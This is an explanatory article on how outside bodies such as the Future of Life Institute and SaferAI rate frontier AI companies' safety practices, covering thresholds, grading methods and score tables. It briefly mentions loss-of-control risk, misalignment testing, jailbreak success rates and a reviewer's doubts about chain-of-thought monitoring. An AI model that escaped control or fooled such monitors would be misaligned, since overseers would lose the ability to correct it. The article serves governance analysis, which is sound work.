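# Independent ratings of frontier AI developers' safety practices

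## What the ratings are and what they judge

Several outside bodies rate the companies that build the most capable AI models on how carefully they manage the dangers those models may pose. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. SaferAI, which specialises in risk management, scores the written safety policies of twelve companies, most recently in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The raters have no legal power over the companies and see little of their internal workings, so they rely mainly on public documents and what the companies choose to tell them. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build products on the models to use the results.

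### The companies and the risks

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The term "frontier AI" has a semi-official definition from an agreement that governments and companies announced in Seoul in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of the agreement, defines it as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. This standard is relative, so the group of frontier developers changes as models improve. Raters also include different companies. The Future of Life Institute grades nine and SaferAI twelve, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear on both lists.

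The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. The ratings concentrate on severe cases of misuse and malfunction. For example, a model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, or help attackers break into computer systems. People might also lose control of an AI system and be unable to correct it or shut it down.

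The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Other risks are more uncertain. Stelling and colleagues nonetheless argue for judging a company's preparations now, because older high-risk industries improved their safety by learning from accidents, and an industry cannot learn that way from irreversible or global harm.

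Besides these severe risks, the Future of Life Institute's Index covers harms that AI products cause today, user privacy, the watermarking of AI-generated content and military use. SaferAI covers only catastrophic risks, so two scores labeled "safety" can concern different dangers.

### What companies publish

The most important document for a rater is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Under the definition Stelling and colleagues use, a framework should both describe the company's practices and justify the claim that they keep risk at an acceptable level. It normally covers how the company looks for risks, what level of danger triggers action, what protections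 it will then apply and who in the company decides.

Frameworks change often. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps an archive of them. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A score applies to only one version of a framework, so it can go out of date within weeks.

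A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A company uses its framework to state in advance how it will treat any model it builds. Although the company writes both documents, readers can compare them to see whether it reports the tests it promised to run.

Raters also use other statements and records. The Future of Life Institute looks at, among other things, companies' standing instructions to their models, their whistleblowing policies, the rewards they offer outsiders who find vulnerabilities, their positions on proposed laws and their handling of safety incidents. It also uses benchmark results from outside bodies, including Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, and the companies' answers to its questionnaire. The benchmark results and much of the incident record have an advantage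 over frameworks and system cards because the company did not write them.

### Thresholds, tests and pauses

Most safety frameworks are based on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two thresholds for biological and chemical risk from the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right equipment attached, it can complete every step of making a biological threat with no human involvement.

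Companies run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do, or help a person do, the harmful thing that the threshold describes. In an uplift trial, for instance, testers measure how much better novices perform a task with the model's help. Other tests put specialist questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before the company added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which put it close to the framework's High threshold.

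Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that reached High until safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. A model that reached Critical would need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. These are pause commitments, meaning pledges to stop developing or deploying a model if its safeguards are inadequate. Meta put its commitment more bluntly, saying it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

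If a company tests a model half-heartedly, the model will seem to fall below the capability threshold, and the framework then requires nothing further. METR therefore checks whether companies say they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, which specialists call elicitation. In December 2025 it found such language in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These counts show only that a provision exists. Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave the company to decide when it applies, and much of the difference between a strong framework and a weak one is how far the text limits that discretion.

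### The promises made at Seoul

Frameworks spread through the industry largely because companies promised to write them. On May 21, 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China.

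The AGORA copy shows that each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it had chosen them and check its models against them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also pledged to assign staff and resources to the work, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders have in checking that they follow their frameworks.

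The pledge lets a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government. A company can therefore publish little and still comply with the letter of the pledge, and a rater who sees only the public record cannot tell whether the company has good reason to withhold information or has nothing to report.

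Four more companies had joined by February 7, 2025, when the UK government added new names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. In December 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. The other eight, including Mistral, had not, although IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

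For some developers, a framework is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law applies to five to eight companies. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These laws give companies a new reason to write frameworks, and perhaps also a reason to avoid specific promises, which are easier to break.

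### The main ratings

METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) compare frameworks by describing what the documents contain. They give no scores, so their comparisons are not ratings. The table lists three ratings, each based on a different kind of evidence.

| Rating | Who runs it | First and latest edition | What it judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
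| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024; July 2026 | Wider practice: documents, survey answers, incidents and some model tests | Letter grades, A+ to F |
| Ratings of safety frameworks | SaferAI | Earlier ratings, then the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues | Documents: the text of safety frameworks | 0 to 100% |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models | December 2026, the only edition | Model behaviour: responses to harmful and harmless requests | One composite score per model |

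Stelling and colleagues also mention AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that, like the AI Safety Index, takes in many company practices beyond the framework.

The newest rating differs most from the rest because it grades models rather than company policy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that testers send each model harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. They combine the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The first edition covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and omits topics such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is debatable. The rating doesn't measure whether a company would halt a dangerous project or protect an employee who reported a safety concern.

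In these ratings, "independent" means that a company does not grade itself, though the rater may still have dealings with the industry. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, which it also scores, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by SaferAI's founder (Campos, 2025). Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risk types that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which build AI models. Such ties can bring expertise and do not show that any score is wrong, but readers should know about them.

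### How to read a rating

To judge any of these ratings, a reader needs to know what the rater looked at, how the rater turned that into a score, and whether the score reflects how careful the company is in practice.

The choice of evidence can determine a company's rating before any grading begins. If raters read only published safety frameworks, a developer with cautious engineers but no published policy would do badly, while one with an excellent policy that its managers ignored would do well. The cutoff date for evidence matters too. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on June 3, 2026, so its grades don't reflect anything companies did after that.

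Raters must make judgements to turn evidence into a score, and they make them differently. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts grade the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each item, and the institute averages their grades. SaferAI uses 65 criteria and sets their weights beforehand. Neither rater has a settled standard to work from, and a score of 60% would not mean that a company had removed 60% of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and observes that companies' emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

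Whether a score reflects how careful a company is in practice is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. This question is the hardest of the three to answer from outside. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their study scores the presence of a commitment and not its quality. The Future of Life Institute tries to get closer to conduct by including incidents and outside tests, but it too depends heavily on what companies disclose. A company's published framework cannot show whether the company follows it. Evidence of that would help most, such as whether the company ran the promised tests before release or delayed a model whose safeguards fell short.

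## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

Seven outside reviewers set the grades in the AI Safety Index. Staff at the Future of Life Institute decide which companies and practices the reviewers look at, gather the evidence and average the results. For the Summer 2026 edition, they sent the reviewers the evidence on June 3, the day they stopped collecting it.

### Gathering the evidence

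The institute starts with 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Each covers one company practice, such as whether a developer pays outsiders to find flaws in how its models behave. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so that readers can follow a company over time, and added two.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best and worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities in current flagship models, by the company and by outsiders | C+ to F |
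| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, protection of safeguards, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use | B- to F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, judged as a plan for managing risk | B- to F |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ to F |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers | B to F |
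| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, positions on proposed laws | B+ to D- |

Most of the evidence comes from desk research. Staff apply the same search rules to every company and prefer company documents to press coverage, though they use investigative journalism for practices companies have not disclosed. They cannot verify individual company claims, so they assume official reports are true.

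The institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20 to fill gaps in the public record. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies. Others cover outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams. This year the institute added questions about each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had responded to the previous surveys.

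Staff then arrange everything in grading sheets, which fill more than 80 pages of the report. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it and an entry for each company. Many sheets also quote related provisions from the EU's Code of Practice and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute includes these provisions as background and does not tie grades to them.

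The sheets also explain Chinese regulation, because the institute thinks comparing companies without that context could mislead reviewers. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies may instead prepare for draft laws and government standards. A reviewer who counted only voluntary documents could wrongly conclude that Chinese companies take less care over safety.

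The evidence on a single company can cover several models. For xAI, the evidence on dangerous-capability tests is about Grok 4.1, the evidence on fine-tuning is about Grok 4.2, and the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3. The grades therefore apply to a company over a period of months rather than to a particular product.

### What the reviewers do

The Future of Life Institute says that the reviewers are volunteers whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Five are professors of computer science or related fields: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

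Reviewers grade only the domains within their expertise. After reading the sheet, they give each company one letter grade for the whole domain, with an optional plus or minus, and may add comments. They don't grade the 37 indicators individually, and the institute sets no weights within a domain, so in Current Harms one reviewer could rely mainly on benchmark scores and another on lawsuits. The institute wants experts to emphasise what they consider most important, but it concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency.

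Each sheet includes a grading scale meant to keep the standards absolute, so in principle every company could earn an A or every company could fail. For Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong independent review and no serious potential for harm. A C means partial assessments, little external input and serious harms "mostly controlled". An F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm.

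Each of these descriptions combines practices that a company may not have together. A company might run excellent internal tests but let no outsider check them. Its testing would then fit the description of an A, and its lack of review that of a D. The scale has no rule for which should prevail. This matters in practice because, according to the sheet, there was no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

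### From evidence to comments

**Risk Assessment.** The indicator on outside testing before release shows how much detail the reviewers receive. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 to test for hacking ability and signs of misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend). OpenAI used a wider group of testers, including the British and American government institutes and the specialist firms Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It gave some outside testers access for two to three weeks. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had commissioned no such testing, and the sheet records no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

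Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its risk assessment. The report criticises payments from developers to testers, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that payment never depends on the findings. Its sharpest criticism is that outside tests of an OpenAI model finished only after the company had put the model into broad internal use, as OpenAI disclosed.

The report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, but its own evidence sheet also has an entry for Meta, whose outside tests finished before broad internal use. The institute recommends this order to OpenAI. Meta received a D+ in the domain and OpenAI a C+, and nobody outside the panel can tell whether the reviewers gave Meta credit for finishing the tests first.

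The domain's focus on current flagship models can also hide recent work. Anthropic ran two human uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. The report therefore lists Anthropic, like every other company, as having no uplift trial on the model under review.

The **Current Harms** domain contains both new indicators. One records serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded, and the other covers military use. The institute argues that real failures test a company's commitments in a way that its documents cannot. It also acknowledges that benchmarks miss many harms, including self-harm linked to chatbots.

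The incident record appears to have had a large effect on grades. Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F, although they have identical average scores on three of the four benchmark collections in the sheet and xAI does better on the fourth. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. Google DeepMind's record also includes incidents, in the form of lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots. The incidents may not explain the whole gap, because Google DeepMind also has stronger watermarking than xAI.

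The indicator on military use covers what a company supplies to armed forces and which rules and safeguards apply. The institute says it added the indicator because failures in military systems can kill people or escalate a conflict, and because defence contracts can tempt a company to put speed before safety or loosen its usage policies.

Anthropic's entry shows how hard this evidence is to grade. The company began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand for a contract permitting any lawful use, because it wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The same entry cites press reports that its Claude model may have contributed to targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where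 a strike killed more than 170 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and the American military was still investigating when evidence collection for the Index ended.

Reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance and criticised its "questionable military engagements". The company still received a B-, the highest grade in the domain. According to the report, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the sheet has entries for all nine companies. Mistral's entry, for instance, lists defence as 10 to 15 percent of its revenue and quotes its chief executive as saying that choices about deployment "are not our business". If the reviewers' comments reflect how they graded, they used the indicator to scrutinise Anthropic but did little to compare it with the other companies.

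The grading scale describes safety failures, resistance to attack and control of serious harms, but gives no guidance on whether a defence contract with strict limits deserves a better grade than no contract. The report also mishandles a quotation. Its results section says xAI is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but the sheet attributes those words to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

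There is a reasonable case for including military use, since a model that helps select targets could cause more harm than one that gives rude answers. But the two new indicators take the Index further from catastrophic risk, because a company's defence sales are weak evidence of whether it could keep control of a dangerous model.

For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute takes its indicators from SaferAI, but its own panel assigns the grades. One indicator is whether a company has turned its view of acceptable risk into measurable thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no number.

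Reviewers nonetheless complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative. The complaint makes sense because OpenAI's figure describes the disaster it wants to avoid, not the test result that should trigger action. According to the sheet, OpenAI's framework does not clearly link its thresholds to specific tests. xAI sets numerical limits on some tests but doesn't explain what safeguards would follow if a model exceeded them, so reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The grades were C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind and D for xAI.

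Four companies have no framework to judge, so the sheet lists broader safety pledges they have signed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

**Existential Safety.** One indicator tracks whether companies publish research on controlling highly capable AI. Staff began with a list kept by AI Lab Watch and added newer papers and companies it had missed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the rest because of this research and their support for outside researchers. Reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy", and none scored above a D+.

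Reviewers also disputed whether the research addresses the right problem. In defining the indicator, the institute lists interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as an example of relevant work. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". In another comment, a reviewer dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as untrustworthy. A company can therefore publish the type of research the indicator covers and still lose marks with a reviewer who doubts the approach. Other specialists might have been more generous, so grades in this domain depend heavily on who is on the panel.

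Three of the four Governance & Accountability indicators cover whistleblowing: how open a company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely use it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta gave reviewers survey answers or related documents to assess. Reviewers gave companies credit for anonymous reporting channels and some protection against retaliation, but found that even the leaders scored near zero on standards for investigating complaints.

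Companies' track records lowered some grades. Reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and gave it a D+ for the domain. They disagreed about how to treat the lack of information on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation. All three companies failed the domain. An absence of complaints could mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak, and the evidence doesn't show which.

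**Information Sharing.** Reviewers could grade this domain with more confidence because much of the evidence is either present or absent. Two indicators track whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a deployed model) and a specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes both, OpenAI publishes only a specification, and xAI publishes some of its prompts. The other six companies publish neither. Anthropic's B+ in this domain is the highest grade in the Index.

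Even so, the grades don't follow directly from these facts. Google DeepMind publishes neither document but received a B-, the same grade as OpenAI. Other indicators, such as reporting to the G7 or openness about extreme risks, must have offset this, but the published grades don't show which.

### Averaging the grades

The Future of Life Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and an F zero. It averages these numbers in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get a company's overall score.

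Anthropic's domain grades, in the order above, are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. In numbers these are 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which it doesn't publish, and rounds them down to produce the letters. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ is also consistent with rounding down, since a B- starts at 2.7.

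The next table repeats the calculation for every company. The last column gives the letter each would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade.

| Company | Average of domain letters | Published score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
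| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine published scores are higher than the average of the letter grades, as one would expect if the institute rounds down. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six of the nine companies' grades, and only Mistral would fail, rather than the three companies that failed in the report.

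Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Z.ai finishes 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade in five domains and a better one in the sixth. This can happen because an F covers all scores from zero up to 0.7, so a company near the top of that range gets the same letter as one at the bottom.

The report's text and table also disagree on some grades. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the table gives it a C. The table is more reliable here because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and all the other overall grades match the cutoffs. The text also says that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the best grade in the table is a D+. The Future of Life Institute's web page adds to the confusion by listing values only for whole letters, not for pluses and minuses.

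Reviewers' individual grades are confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank, but it means readers cannot see how far they disagreed or how much a score depends on one person. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that the panel split between A and F. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.02, roughly enough to turn its C into a C+. The effect would be larger if fewer reviewers graded the domain.

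### Six equal domains

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so publishing information counts as much as having a credible plan to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute explains why it includes existential safety, which it says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address, but it does not explain in its methodology why it weights the domains equally.

Equal weighting raises the leading companies' scores more than it affects their rank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received their lowest grade in Existential Safety and their highest in Information Sharing. Using the numerical values of the letter grades, Anthropic's average would fall from 2.55 to 2.37 if Existential Safety counted double, and to 2.40 if Information Sharing were excluded. Neither change would alter the order of the top four companies.

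Giving existential safety more weight would make the overall grade more relevant to the worst risks. It would also make the grade more dependent on the reviewers' opinions, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a document but not whether its plan for a future system would work.

### A grader that also campaigns

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern a company's dealings with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. The institute organised that statement and also published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

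The survey indicator can be defended because a company that answers outsiders' questions is more transparent than one that refuses, and its answers give reviewers facts they could not find elsewhere. But a company that responds can benefit twice, for taking part and for what it discloses. The statement indicator is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, because a company could disclose everything about its models and still believe that a ban is bad policy.

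Neither indicator can explain the large gaps between companies. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to the overall score, while Anthropic leads Meta by 1.34. An extra 0.07 can still change a grade near a boundary. It would lift xAI, which did not answer the survey, from 0.65 to 0.72 and out of the failing grades.

The Future of Life Institute's advocacy could have more influence through its choice of indicators and panel members. One indicator judges how companies engage with proposed AI safety laws, a subject on which the institute and some reviewers have taken sides. On the institute's web page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute openly seeks to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and its report urges them to honour their promises to pause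 even if competitors do not.

None of this shows that the grades are wrong. Campaigners can collect accurate evidence, and the institute publishes its sheets with links to the sources, so companies and critics can check for mistakes. The objection is stronger when a grade depends on agreement with a policy position than when it depends on a fact, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release. But reviewers grade whole domains, so a reader who rejects the institute's views on a ban or on regulation can't remove those items and recalculate the score.

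## How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

SaferAI publishes its score for every item it judges and the weights it uses to combine the scores. A reader who disagrees with an item can remove it and recalculate a company's total, which the AI Safety Index doesn't allow. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They publish each score with the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The commentary runs to more than 100,000 words.

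The study appeared in December 2025, and SaferAI later revised it. It covers twelve companies that published a framework, as they had promised at Seoul. The scorers read only those frameworks, whereas SaferAI's 2024 edition also covered system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something it did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described how it searched its models for unforeseen dangers. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still follows it.

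A broader comparison could favour large companies, because they publish far more than small ones. But with the narrow scope, a company gets no credit for careful work it describes outside its safety framework.

### Where the criteria come from

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from a 2025 paper in which its founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues proposed a general method for managing AI risk. The method draws on industries with decades of practice, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. SaferAI explains in its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that it combined those industries' methods with existing practice at AI companies, then turned the result into a rating system.

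The criteria fall into four groups, which SaferAI calls dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the steps by which each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
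- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it is willing to accept in each area it covers. The company can do so in words or by describing a scenario, and it can use different units for different dangers, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. Meta scored 75% on this criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

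### Risk tolerance and if-then rules

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. Ideally, it combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

A company can't observe that chance directly, so it needs two kinds of indirect measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, usually a test of what the model can do. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level too.

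Suppose a company adopts the $500 million tolerance for cyberattacks that people carry out with its model. Its risk indicator is whether the model can solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. Its control indicator is how often people succeed in jailbreaking the model, which means tricking it into helping with an attack. The rule might be that if the model matches a professional, jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. If the company can't get the rate that low, it must stop deployment or development until it can.

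The company still has to explain why 1% is the right figure. It would need to estimate how many attackers would try, how many would get through and how much damage they would do, then show that the chance of a $500 million loss stays below 1% a year. Without this step, nothing connects the rule's precise numbers to the amount of harm the company said it would accept.

No company in the study has a complete rule of this kind. OpenAI has part of one for AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could in principle check whether that threshold has been met. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, or on stating its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI puts numbers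 on severe harm but doesn't say what chance of it would be acceptable.

Some companies also let their required safeguards depend on what competitors do. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Readers of a framework with such a clause can't tell in advance what the company will do.

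### From a sentence to a score

Scorers choose one of seven values for each criterion. The values are closer together at the two ends, partly because Stelling and colleagues think the difference between no mention and a slight mention needs more precision than differences in the middle.

| Score | What the scorers find in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
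| 25% | Some information, but sparse and underdeveloped |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The criterion on external audit shows how a company's wording affects its score. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" and promises to seek outside experts' advice when it assesses its models and safeguards. The scorers gave it 90%. G42 specified an activity, a frequency and a purpose, so skipping a year's audit would break its commitment.

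xAI scored 10% on the same criterion. In its framework, it wrote that it "may also provide" unredacted versions of its safety publications to government agencies or to outside testers it has vetted. The scorers noted that xAI describes what access outside reviewers would get, but found no commitment to an independent audit. xAI could give nothing to anyone and still comply with its framework.

xAI's earlier text was firmer. In its draft of February 2025 the company committed to have outsiders test its safeguards, and it dropped that commitment from the final version in August. The change lowered its score for external audit and for two other criteria on outside checks. Google DeepMind made a similar change. It had written that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated" as testing and analysis of threats continued. In the next version it wrote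 that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its score for monitoring safeguards fell, though it still received 50%.

Stelling and colleagues mark down words like "may" because a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises. Some criteria reward companies for letting independent auditors verify what they do, which can make up for some cautious wording. Even so, the rule favours a company that promises freely over one that hedges because it takes its promises seriously, and scorers who read only the text can't tell the two apart.

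SaferAI's scores describe how well a company has written its policy, but the scale's wording can lead readers to think they measure how well the company has implemented it. SaferAI describes a score of 90% as a sign that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", although its scorers see only documents. When SaferAI released scores on 65 criteria in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

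### From 65 scores to one

SaferAI scores each dimension as a weighted average of its criteria, with weights based on its own view of each criterion's importance. A company can meet some goals in either of two ways, such as testing thoroughly itself or having outsiders do so, and SaferAI counts only the better score. The four dimensions have equal weight in the overall score. Anthropic's dimension scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% average 34.25%, which SaferAI publishes as 34%.

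| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
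| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

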